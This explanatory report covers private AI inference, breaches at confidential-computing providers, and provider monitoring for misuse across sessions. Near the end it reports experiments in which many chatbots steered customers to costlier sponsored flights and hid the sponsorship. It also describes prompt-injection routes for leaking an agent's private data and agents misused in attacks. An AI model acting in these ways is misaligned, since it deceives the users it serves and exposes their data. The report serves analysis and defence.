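At NEAR AI, the TEE was working, but the attacker took control of SGLang, the open-source program inside it that runs the model and handles the plaintext prompts. Miller traces the attack to two mistakes. NEAR AI had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, and a flaw in the company's own proxy, which filters incoming requests, let an outsider reach them.

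NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) appeared on November 9, the day after the company says requests were exposed. It gives this account of the damage:

| Data | What NEAR AI reports |
|---|---|
| Requests on one inference server on November 8, including those in confidential mode | The attacker could have read them |
| Names, email addresses and some billing details of about 100 users of Private Chat, a discontinued product | The attacker downloaded them |
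| Chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents | The attacker took them |
| Access keys of two business customers | Exposed in logs, since revoked |
| Stored Private Chat conversations and uploaded files | No sign of access |

The 18 agents ran on an older system without a TEE, so all the data that NEAR AI confirmed as taken came from outside a TEE, although the attacker got in through a server that had one. For someone with a personal agent, having the agent's history stolen may be worse than having a single request stolen, because the history can contain months of messages and tool results.

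NEAR AI installed a fix on all its inference servers, replaced its credentials and took Private Chat offline. It also promised to examine the software inside and around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

Miller dates the attack to between November 6 and 8, whereas the company mentions exposed requests only for November 8. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that NEAR AI told users who had not heard from it that they need not do anything. But NEAR AI had not said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the affected server, or whether that server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which uses NEAR AI's protected machines for one of its models.

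### Venice: a key outside the encryption

Venice advertises end-to-end encryption between the user and a protected machine that another company runs. The user's device sends the encrypted prompt and a key that the machine uses to encrypt the answer.

In Venice's system, this key travels in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's own server rewrites every time. A security researcher known as KTibow realized that an insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could substitute another key and read the answer. An agent's answers include its tool calls, so reading them could reveal, for example, that the agent was looking for a restaurant that avoids Sichuan pepper.

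In a post on X on November 25, KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the conversation, and the user's earlier messages would then appear in the answer. KTibow demonstrated a weakness in the design but did not show that anyone at either company had used it.

### What volunteer reviewers found and missed

Volunteers had reviewed the same Venice code four times since March without noticing the problem. Miller did one of those reviews, and Juraj Bednar, a hackerspace founder who had built a program for encrypting requests to Venice, did two.

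Volunteers can do this work because the services publish source code and attestation records. The volunteers compare the two and look for anything the server's operator could change without altering the attestation. Trail of Bits looked for the same kind of weakness in WhatsApp's system, but as a paid auditor with inside access.

The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, came closer to finding the attack. It had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August it reported that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outsiders away from them. But teemoon acknowledged that its audits missed both steps of the attack: the proxy had a flaw, and one of the administrative functions could run an attacker's code.

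The warnings about Phala and NEAR AI suggest that even after someone finds a problem, it can be hard to get the company to read the report, recognize its importance and act on it. A reward programme gives companies a process for this, but Miller knows of none that covers these private inference services. The only professional audit Miller found was zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, software that all three services depend on.

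### What a careful client could have noticed

A client is the program on the user's side that connects to the service and checks its attestation. How much these checks could have helped depends on where the failure occurred.

| Service | Where the failure occurred | Could a client have noticed from attestation records? | Who else could have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | The protection was switched off | Probably, if it insisted on valid attestation for the server that received the prompt | Developers who examined how Phala routed its traffic |
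| NEAR AI | Software inside the protection was flawed | No, because the server was running the published software | Reviewers who read the public settings and code |
| Venice | A key travelled outside the protection | No, because the protected machine was genuine | Reviewers who studied the whole path of a request |

Even at Phala, many users could not make the check. Most of the traffic came through OpenRouter, which received the prompts in readable form before passing them on. A user's device cannot refuse to connect to an unprotected server if another company chooses the server and makes the connection.

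After an attack like the one on NEAR AI, attestation records still help outsiders establish which versions were running and when.

### Why the known failures come from small, open services

These cases are too few to show how often confidential computing fails. Services that use TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day, so Miller considers them overrepresented among the three removed providers. But only one of the three, Phala, is such a service. Two of the break-ins Moore found may well have involved ordinary servers, where a TEE could have helped.

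Small providers probably also make mistakes that larger ones would catch. Apple and Meta have more security staff, but outsiders have found serious flaws in their systems too.

Public knowledge of these failures depends partly on how much the companies publish. NEAR AI makes its code and settings public, so Miller could trace the missing password. Phala had also reported an earlier incident in June. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) states that an attacker had altered some customers' protected machines and might have read secrets stored in their settings.

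Other companies disclose less. OpenRouter noted that some affected providers had published nothing about the November findings. Google does not publish the programs behind its Private AI Compute, so volunteers could not have found a missing password there. So the lack of similar reports about a closed service is only weak evidence that it is safer.

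## Detecting misuse when the provider does not read or keep the content

A provider that keeps no prompts has nothing for an intruder or a court to collect, but it also has little evidence if someone uses its model to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that serious misuse of their strongest models may become visible only across many sessions. But some of their business customers, including banks, hospitals and law firms, want the provider to keep nothing. During 2026 the two companies first took opposite sides on this issue, then arrived at similar designs in which the customer stores the record and automated systems check it.

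### Why providers want to look across sessions

Services with zero data retention (ZDR) already check for misuse, but their software examines each request separately and then discards it. Axios reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Either question alone could come from a person protecting the company, but the two together might come from someone preparing an attack.

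*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real attack on about 50 organizations, taken from an Anthropic report. An AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This is good evidence that an attack can extend over many sessions, but it doesn't show how long a provider must keep prompts to notice one.

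Monitoring may also protect the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some misuse involves credentials stolen from a business. OpenAI also wants to catch agents that depart from what the user wanted, for instance by continuing after the user tells them to stop. Catching such agents matters to anyone whose agent can send mail or spend money.

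A regulated company that let Anthropic store its data had to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. Other rules limit who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and the company's own reviewers already have the training and clearance to read them. These customers objected more to an outside company reading their data than to the monitoring itself.

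### June: Anthropic requires 30 days of retention

The retention rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as models needing extra precautions. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that prompts and responses remain in storage for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. If a customer uses the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the data stays in that cloud.

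Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that the rule overrode existing ZDR agreements and that customers could not opt out. They could keep ZDR only by using older Claude models. Anthropic applies the retention setting to a whole workspace, one division of a customer's account, so a company that wanted both arrangements needed separate workspaces. Forrester also warns that any software supplier could switch its product to Fable 5 before its customers had assessed the change.

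By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read the retained conversations. Automated systems check them, and if they flag one, a reviewer from a small approved group may open it. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and obtain a record of access. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety.

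CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the new models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is probably too broad, because the GDPR lets companies use outside firms to store personal data under certain conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* makes the weaker claim that retention by the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR.

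In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It still considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

### August: OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI announced a system that would look for patterns across requests without giving its employees access to the content. OpenAI criticized recent deployments that required customers to let the provider keep sensitive data, without naming Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the *Wall Street Journal* saw the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's dissatisfied customers, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the first testers.

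Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, describes the data flow from OpenAI's guide for developers. Combined with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence for a customer with ZDR:

1. The customer sends a request, and a safety classifier, a program that sorts text by type of risk, checks the prompt and response.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts both the prompt and the response.
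3. The system writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer may not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is, but no copy.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they identify a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert.
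6. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and may share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

"Zero data retention" here means only that OpenAI has no copy of the data. A copy still exists elsewhere for up to 30 days. Because an agent resends its history, a single record from late in a task could contain every message and file the agent has read.

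OpenAI has a second arrangement, Private Retention, for when it withdraws a customer's ZDR on a particular model. OpenAI then stores the content itself in encrypted logs. In its August announcement, it said that customers would control the keys to content on its infrastructure and that its employees would have no copy of the keys. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise to go on offering ZDR and still apply something close to Anthropic's June rule, except that its employees should be unable to open a conversation even after an alert.

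### September: Anthropic announces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It would let customers keep the monitoring data in their own accounts at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under their own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Automated systems would analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any alerts to the customer, whose employees would investigate them.

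Anthropic offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options. A company that turns on only customer storage has its logs in its own cloud but has not ruled out review by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and transfer the data.

The Stack reports that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, so CX Today's headline that Anthropic dropped its retention requirement is misleading.

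Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design. Eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks helped decide who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data. Help Net Security cautions that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. The announcement names no organization representing individual users or the people whose messages and records a customer's agent might read.

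Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this as a temporary arrangement that the company may withdraw, including in response to misuse. Checks on individual requests continued, but Anthropic waived for these customers the retention it had called essential a few weeks earlier.

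### The two systems in December

On September 22, OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing to its API customers in phases. It had promised a technical white paper, which Miller cites in his November article on private inference.

EFS entered public beta in late November, according to a November 24 report by Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. The alerts, which Anthropic calls Safety Cases, contain no prompts or responses. Customers can collect them from their own storage or feed them into their security software. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, Amazon or Google runs the checks and the data stays in that company's environment. Support for Microsoft's Foundry service was still to come.

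| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | The customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | The customer's storage at Amazon or Google, if it chooses this option |
| What is stored | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can add a key, and OpenAI's key alone then cannot decrypt a record | The customer, if it chooses this option |
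| What software reads the content | OpenAI's automated safety systems | Automated safety systems run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google |
| What signal reaches the provider | The category and severity of an alert | Anthropic's announcement mentions only signals to the customer |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer investigates, and OpenAI decides whether to act | The customer's employees |
| What a wrongly flagged customer can do | Check its own records and share content with OpenAI in an appeal | Clear the alert internally; the announcement describes no appeal to Anthropic |
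| Availability | Phased introduction since September 22 | Public beta since late November |

Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may act against an account on the basis of an alert's category and severity. A wrongly flagged customer can appeal, but the most convincing defence would be the conversation itself. Sharing it is voluntary, though a customer that refuses may have little other evidence. A law firm, for example, might be unable to show OpenAI a privileged document even if it would clear the firm immediately.

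### Custody, human access and automated access

If the records are moved to the customer's cloud, the AI provider keeps no lasting copy, so a court that wanted the stored conversations would have to go to the customer or its cloud company. Keeping the provider's employees out of the records is a separate protection. Anthropic's June rule offered some of this protection but left custody with Anthropic or its cloud partners. OpenAI's Private Retention goes further by using keys that its employees do not have.

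Neither protection hides the content from the provider's software. Automated systems have to decrypt a record to analyse it, so a customer that holds the key must let them use the key. The provider's servers can also read every request during inference. Confidential computing, such as OpenAI's Private Inference, is meant to prevent this.

Automated access can turn into human access if an engineer changes the software to copy what it reads. Audit logs in the customer's cloud might show an unexpected request for a record, but not what the software did with the text afterwards. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese news report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but difficult to verify.

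Customers also take on new work. Convective warns that a company may now hold up to 30 days of encrypted AI conversations, which its own access controls and retention policy have to cover. Gogia notes that ZDR also moves investigations to the customer without making them any easier. A bank with a large security department can investigate alerts at any hour, but a small medical practice might have nobody qualified to do it.

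### What zero data retention leaves out

OpenAI manually reviews the suspected child abuse images it keeps despite zero data retention (ZDR), because US law requires the company to report such material. If the software flags an innocent picture by mistake, an employee may see it. Anthropic can store the data it retains for more than 30 days if the data is part of a safety investigation or the law requires it.

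Some product features need stored data. Anthropic excludes beta products from its ZDR agreements unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer. Its Files API lets a program reuse uploaded documents in later conversations, and Anthropic keeps those documents until the customer deletes them. When a customer asks for answers in a fixed data format, Anthropic may store some data for up to 24 hours. Agents often need to return to a file or produce output that another program can read, so an agent could leave data stored with Anthropic even if its owner has signed a ZDR agreement.

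Consumer plans leave the largest gap in protection for personal agents. OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans because the company already kept those conversations. A bank's agent could therefore handle a customer's account details under EFS while the customer's own agent sends the same details to Anthropic under a consumer plan with none of these protections.

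### The case for keeping the data

Both companies accept that software can compare today's request with last week's only if something has kept a trace of last week's. The trace can be less than the full conversation, but the full conversation is the most useful if an alert turns out to be serious. An investigator who can read it may be able to tell a security researcher from a criminal. A provider that receives only the alert's category and severity has to guess, and may suspend the wrong customer or leave a dangerous one alone. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers still help by confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms.

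A reviewer at the provider is also independent of the customer. A company has good reason to investigate when a thief is using its credentials, but if the company is responsible for the misuse, sending the alert only to its own employees leaves it to judge its own conduct. The people a cyberattack would harm are not parties to the contract between the provider and the customer, and they may be better off with an outside reviewer.

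Anthropic was willing to lose business over the June rule, which makes it more credible that the company believed in it. But its announcements included no figures for how much misuse it had found by comparing sessions, or how much it would have missed without 30 days of data. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but did not show why that period should be 30 days.

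### The case against keeping it

Storing prompts is dangerous whatever the purpose. Thirty days of an agent's requests could contain much of a person's mailbox, including messages that friends and colleagues wrote in confidence. Those friends and colleagues never agreed to have their messages kept and probably do not know about it. The theft of agents' histories from NEAR AI and the court order for ChatGPT conversations were both possible only because a company had kept the data.

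Forrester raises the possibility of government access. It notes that the 30-day retention period matches one in a White House executive order on AI companies that share their models with the government before release, and concludes that safety monitoring and government visibility are now related. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order, as Forrester describes it, concerns voluntary access to models, not to customers' prompts. The general worry about government access is more reasonable, since a government can demand any records that a provider has.

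A rule that applies to every customer also affects a very large number of innocent people in order to catch a few, which might be justified if nothing less intrusive would work. OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's EFS both suggest that a provider can run checks across sessions without holding the content or letting its employees read it. If they work as described, the argument for keeping some information between sessions is considerably stronger than the argument for leaving it with the provider. Neither system has run long enough, or has enough published results, to show whether investigations suffer when the provider's employees cannot see the evidence.

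### Safety checks inside protected hardware

Customers of both systems have to trust the provider's statement that only software reads their content. Remote attestation could give them better evidence if the checks ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues in the abstract of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that such technology can support strong safety checks without routine human access.

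Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, already does a version of this. According to its *Security and Privacy FAQ*, automated safeguards inside the TEE check the model's responses in Tinfoil's chat service against part of the company's usage policy. If they find a violation, Tinfoil may receive a flag and the conversation's ID, but not the conversation. Tinfoil can link the flag to the user's account, so it learns which customer may have broken a rule. Tinfoil's client software checks on every connection that the TEE is running the published code and model weights.

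Checks that compare sessions are harder to fit into Apple's and Meta's confidential computing designs, because their servers discard personal data after answering a request. These checks need stored records, and an intruder who broke into the TEE could read them. The customer could store the records encrypted and release the key only to attested software. That would reduce the risk between checks, but an intruder could still read the records while the software was processing them.

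A provider may also want to keep its misuse checks secret so that people cannot study how to evade them. But if it published only a hash of each version, as Meta does with its models, outsiders could not tell whether an updated check had started looking for something unrelated to safety.

Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems that remain. Appeals are particularly difficult because, if the software flags a harmless conversation, nobody at the provider can open it to correct the mistake unless the customer gives up the privacy that the system was built to protect.

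## When the user's interests differ from the provider's

An agent can keep its user's data secret from the provider and still act against the user's interests. It might recommend an expensive flight because the airline pays a commission, or report something in the user's messages to the police. The company that trains the model and writes its instructions largely decides how the agent behaves. Confidential computing protects the data whether or not those instructions favour the user.

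### Four conflicts of interest

Hiding the data removes part of the problem in each of these cases.

| Who has a conflict with the provider | What hiding the data prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A business that competes with the provider | The provider reading the business's plans or training a model on them | The provider's control over prices and terms, and an agent that may recommend the provider's own products |
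| A researcher working on the same problem | The provider reading unpublished drafts or training on them | The provider hearing about the work elsewhere and spending far more computing power on it |
| A shopper the provider could advertise to | The provider building an advertising profile from the shopper's messages | An agent that reads the messages itself and steers the shopper towards a sponsor |
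| A person a government wants reported | The provider handing over old conversations | A law or order that makes the provider change the agent so that it reports people |

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, by the developer Simon Willison (2026), gives an example of the first conflict. A company discusses its future plans with ChatGPT, and six months later a competitor asks the model what that company might do next. Willison complains that AI companies don't make clear what they mean by using data to improve their models, so customers can't judge this risk.

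Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not train on what its enterprise customers send or receive by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of training. Enterprise customers therefore already have a promise against the leak Willison describes, and hiding the data would replace that promise with a technical barrier.

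### Green's argument that private inference is not enough

Matthew Green used the dinner example to argue that private inference does not settle whom an agent serves. Private inference means running a model so that the provider can't see the data. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A useful agent needs broad access to the user's messages, files and accounts.
2. To finish most tasks, it also has to send information out, in search queries, invitations and bookings.
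3. Private inference hides the data while the model runs, but it doesn't limit what the agent sends out.
4. Whoever designs the model and writes its instructions decides what it sends.
5. Private inference therefore cannot ensure that the agent works for the user.

Green accepts that private inference probably keeps the data from the company running the model, but the agent can still send that data elsewhere. For example, an agent on a protected server could send thirty facts about a user's dinner guests to a stronger, unprotected model and ask it to find a restaurant. This design would be efficient, and it would expose those facts even though every protection worked as intended. If the agent's designer also ran the search service, it could learn what users want from conversations it had promised not to read.

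The first three premises clearly hold for the dinner. They matter less for an agent that only summarizes messages, because it doesn't need to contact anyone.

The fourth premise is only partly true. Software on the user's device can limit what data leaves it, whatever the model's designer prefers. PlanTwin does this with a list of permitted operations. Green overlooks such software in concluding that any protection against a disloyal design must come from law, politics and corporate incentives. But on most phones, the company that supplies the agent would probably write the limiting software too. The software would protect the user from that company only if someone else wrote it or could check it.

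### Whether Apple's agent can reach the internet

A reader replied that Green had misunderstood Apple's plans for Siri. According to this reader, software on the phone coordinates each request, Siri gets its general knowledge from an index that Apple has already collected from the web, and the agent has no access to the public internet. The reader had not kept any sources for these claims and was unsure how such an agent could book a table.

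Apple's documents only partly support the reply. In April 2026, before the new Siri came out, Apple said on its Apple Intelligence privacy page that a feature needing current information can use Search "to go out to the web", for example when someone asks Siri about current events. This shows that requests could lead to web searches, but not whether the model or Apple's search service contacted the websites.

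In a September 2026 version of its notice on Siri's suggestions and search, Apple says it may estimate a user's location from their internet address, and may process and store the information it receives with outside service providers. The notice covers search in general, so readers can't tell from it how much of a private conversation the new Siri might put into a query.

If the reader is right, fewer outsiders would receive the agent's queries, and a malicious website would have less chance to influence the agent. But Apple would then both design the agent and run the search service, the combination that worried Green. When making a booking, the agent would still send the guests' details to a restaurant or the company behind a booking app.

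Apple also has a financial interest in where searches go. The Next Web reports that Google, which supplies models for Siri in a deal worth about $1 billion a year, is Apple's largest source of search revenue. This interest is a reason to want public rules for what Siri may send, though it is not evidence that Apple misuses queries.

### How strangers gain the same power

A stranger can also use prompt injection to control what an agent sends out. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent put the contents of a private conversation into a search query or a calendar invitation.

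Green uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make this possible: the agent can read private data, it reads text from people the user has no reason to trust, and it can send information out. Removing any one blocks the theft. But an agent arranging the dinner needs all three, because it must read the guests' replies, compare them with the user's messages and send the invitations.

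Private inference does not help against planted instructions, because the agent reads them inside the protected server and sends the data out by a route it is allowed to use. Encrypted computation does not help either, because the server would correctly process the instructions without being able to read them, and the user's device would decrypt the harmful tool call.

Green describes OpenAI's response, a "lockdown mode" that restricts ChatGPT's web searches because a search could carry a user's sensitive documents to an attacker. The restriction makes the agent safer, but the agent can no longer look for a restaurant. Asking the user to approve each outgoing message keeps the agent more useful, but the user has to read every message carefully and notice any detail that shouldn't be there.

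A provider's instructions affect every user, while an injected message usually affects only the people whose agents read it. But the provider has a reputation to protect and can be sued, which may not be true of a stranger with a disposable email address.

### AI in encrypted conversations

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects to how companies are adding AI to encrypted messaging. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) assumes that a conversation is private to the people in it. End-to-end encryption keeps the messaging company out, but nobody can guarantee what happens to a message after it reaches a phone. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the phone. If the AI runs on a company's server, the user's protection depends on a trusted execution environment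 (TEE). Attestation can identify the TEE but cannot prove that it has no flaws.

*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a blog post introducing an article for the ACLU, makes a similar case against WhatsApp's Private Processing. It calls the foundations of confidential computing shaky, especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and recommends that any AI used in a chat run locally.

Meta argues that people can get help with their messages without giving Meta access to them. In 2026 the company extended this approach to chats with the AI itself. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes two features that use Private Processing. Incognito Chat is text-only, and Side Chat, which is planned, would let someone privately consult Meta AI about a WhatsApp conversation without interrupting it.

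*Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, an outside commentary, adds an argument in Meta's favour. Someone who doesn't feel safe asking an AI about a worrying symptom may not ask, so a lack of privacy can do harm even if nobody reads the chat. This is a good reason to offer private inference to people who would otherwise use an ordinary chatbot, but a weaker reason to add AI to a conversation that end-to-end encryption already protects.

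A conversation also involves people who never chose the assistant. In the dinner example, the guest told a friend about their marriage problems but didn't choose to tell the friend's agent. Similarly, if one member of a group asks for a summary, the server processes everyone's messages. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* raises the question of whether users can protect a conversation when the people they write to turn on an assistant.

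The EFF wants users to have an accessible way to turn off AI access. It also wants AI built into a device to be kept out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, though one person's consent does not cover the other people in the conversation. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, has gone further. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that Signal's iPhone and Android apps now include a barrier, on by default, against agents reading chats. The EFF calls the barrier useful, but it also limits what agents can do, because the details of a dinner arranged on Signal would have to reach the agent some other way.

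### When a government wants the agent to report

An agent that reads all of a person's messages could also look for signs of a crime and report them. Green points out that this would not require breaking encryption, because the phone has already decrypted the messages for the agent. A provider might need to do little more than change the agent's instructions.

Green cites British rules for encrypted messaging services and similar proposals in the European Commission as precedents. Britain can also order companies to change their systems, which may affect devices in other countries. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. A company could therefore choose to have its agents report suspected crimes to the company, which would pass the serious cases to the police. Green compares this with Apple's 2021 proposal to check users'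 photos for child abuse images.

Mullin (2026) warned in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote* on December 4 that the US Congress could include the STOP CSAM Act in a defence bill it was likely to vote on the following week. The act targets child sexual abuse material, but the EFF considers it a threat to the privacy and security of everyone who uses encrypted messaging. The warning is about messaging services, so it is weaker evidence of what lawmakers might demand of agents.

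Safety checks raise a similar concern even without a government order. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view of Moxie Marlinspike, who is known for Signal and opposes AI surveillance of users. The comparison to mass surveillance is fairer for a system that reports people to the authorities than for one that only refuses a dangerous request.

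Victims of serious crimes have a strong interest in having those crimes detected, so the user's wish for secrecy can't always come first. But if agents monitored 100 million users and wrongly reported one in a thousand each year, 100,000 innocent people a year would come under suspicion.

### The dispute over private Codex sessions

In September 2026, a conflict between a provider and its customer became public. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on problems about fluid motion. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. According to Willison, their breakthrough came on August 15.

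OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company began its own effort on September 1 after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. By September 5, a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI later realized that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved a related problem.

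Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. The company replied that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer the question about training. Buckmaster wrote that this was not an accusation, and admitted not knowing whether OpenAI had used the data.

OpenAI's public account changed within about a day:

- On September 8, OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considered it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.
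- On the evening of September 9, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes both statements.

The second statement is stronger but covers a shorter period. That period includes the August breakthrough, which would have been the most valuable material to copy, but not the earlier months of work, so the doubt the first statement left about older data remains.

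Other evidence favours OpenAI. The company says the proofs differ significantly, and that the two teams proved different results even on the related Euler equations. It also gave separate groups of agents every version of the Navier–Stokes problem, so they could have found a similar approach independently. Joseph Perla, who heads a company that sells OpenAI-compatible software, told Axios that all AI labs read chats and copy ideas. Neither Axios nor *Smithsonian Magazine* reports that Perla gave any evidence for this.

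Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports a related complaint from a second mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden. He accuses OpenAI of giving a misleading answer about whether private ChatGPT sessions were used in the training behind another of its mathematical results. OpenAI had not publicly responded to Thom's posts, so this is only his account.

The dispute shows how hard it is for customers to find out whether OpenAI took their work, though it does not show that OpenAI took anyone's. If Codex had run on servers whose operator could not read or keep the sessions, and outsiders could verify this, OpenAI could have given a much better answer to Buckmaster's question.

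But hiding the sessions would not have stopped OpenAI from competing. OpenAI says it started because of a rumour, then spent millions of dollars on computing. Willison suggests that just knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to prompt such an effort.

### Experiments on chatbots with sponsors

Advertising creates a conflict in a more ordinary setting. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Three months later, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models behave when a company's interests conflict with a customer's.

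In the main experiment, each model acted as a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The model's instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour those airlines. A customer asked for a flight, and the model chose between a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsors at random so that the models' biases about particular airlines would not distort the results.

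Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and disclosed the sponsorship. The table shows the results for five models, averaged over customers and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after bringing up a sponsored alternative |
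|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude favoured the sponsor least often, but when it mentioned the sponsor, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. None of the models gave false facts about the flights, so a customer who checked every statement would have found nothing wrong but could still have missed the reason for the recommendation.

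The models also treated customers differently. They recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well-off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer. To separate the possible causes, Wu and colleagues fitted this formula to the recommendations:

*P* = σ(*α* + *β*(*c*<sub>n</sub> − *c*<sub>s</sub>)/*w* + *γrc*<sub>s</sub>)

*P* is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, and σ converts the sum in brackets to a number between 0 and 1. The ordinary flight costs *c*<sub>n</sub>, the sponsored one costs *c*<sub>s</sub>, the customer's wealth is *w*, and the commission rate is *r*. *α* is the model's baseline tendency to favor the sponsor, while *β* and *γ* are how much weight it gives to the customer's cost and to the company's commission. Paying $700 extra uses up 35% of the wealth of a customer with $2,000, but only 0.35% for a customer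 with $200,000.

Most models moderately or strongly favored the sponsor by default. Their choices also depended on the customer's cost, but less consistently on the size of the commission. This suggests they were mostly following the hint in their instructions rather than calculating what would earn the company most.

Instructing models to serve only the customer made many of them less likely to recommend the sponsor, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

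*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, though individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0%. For the OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero.

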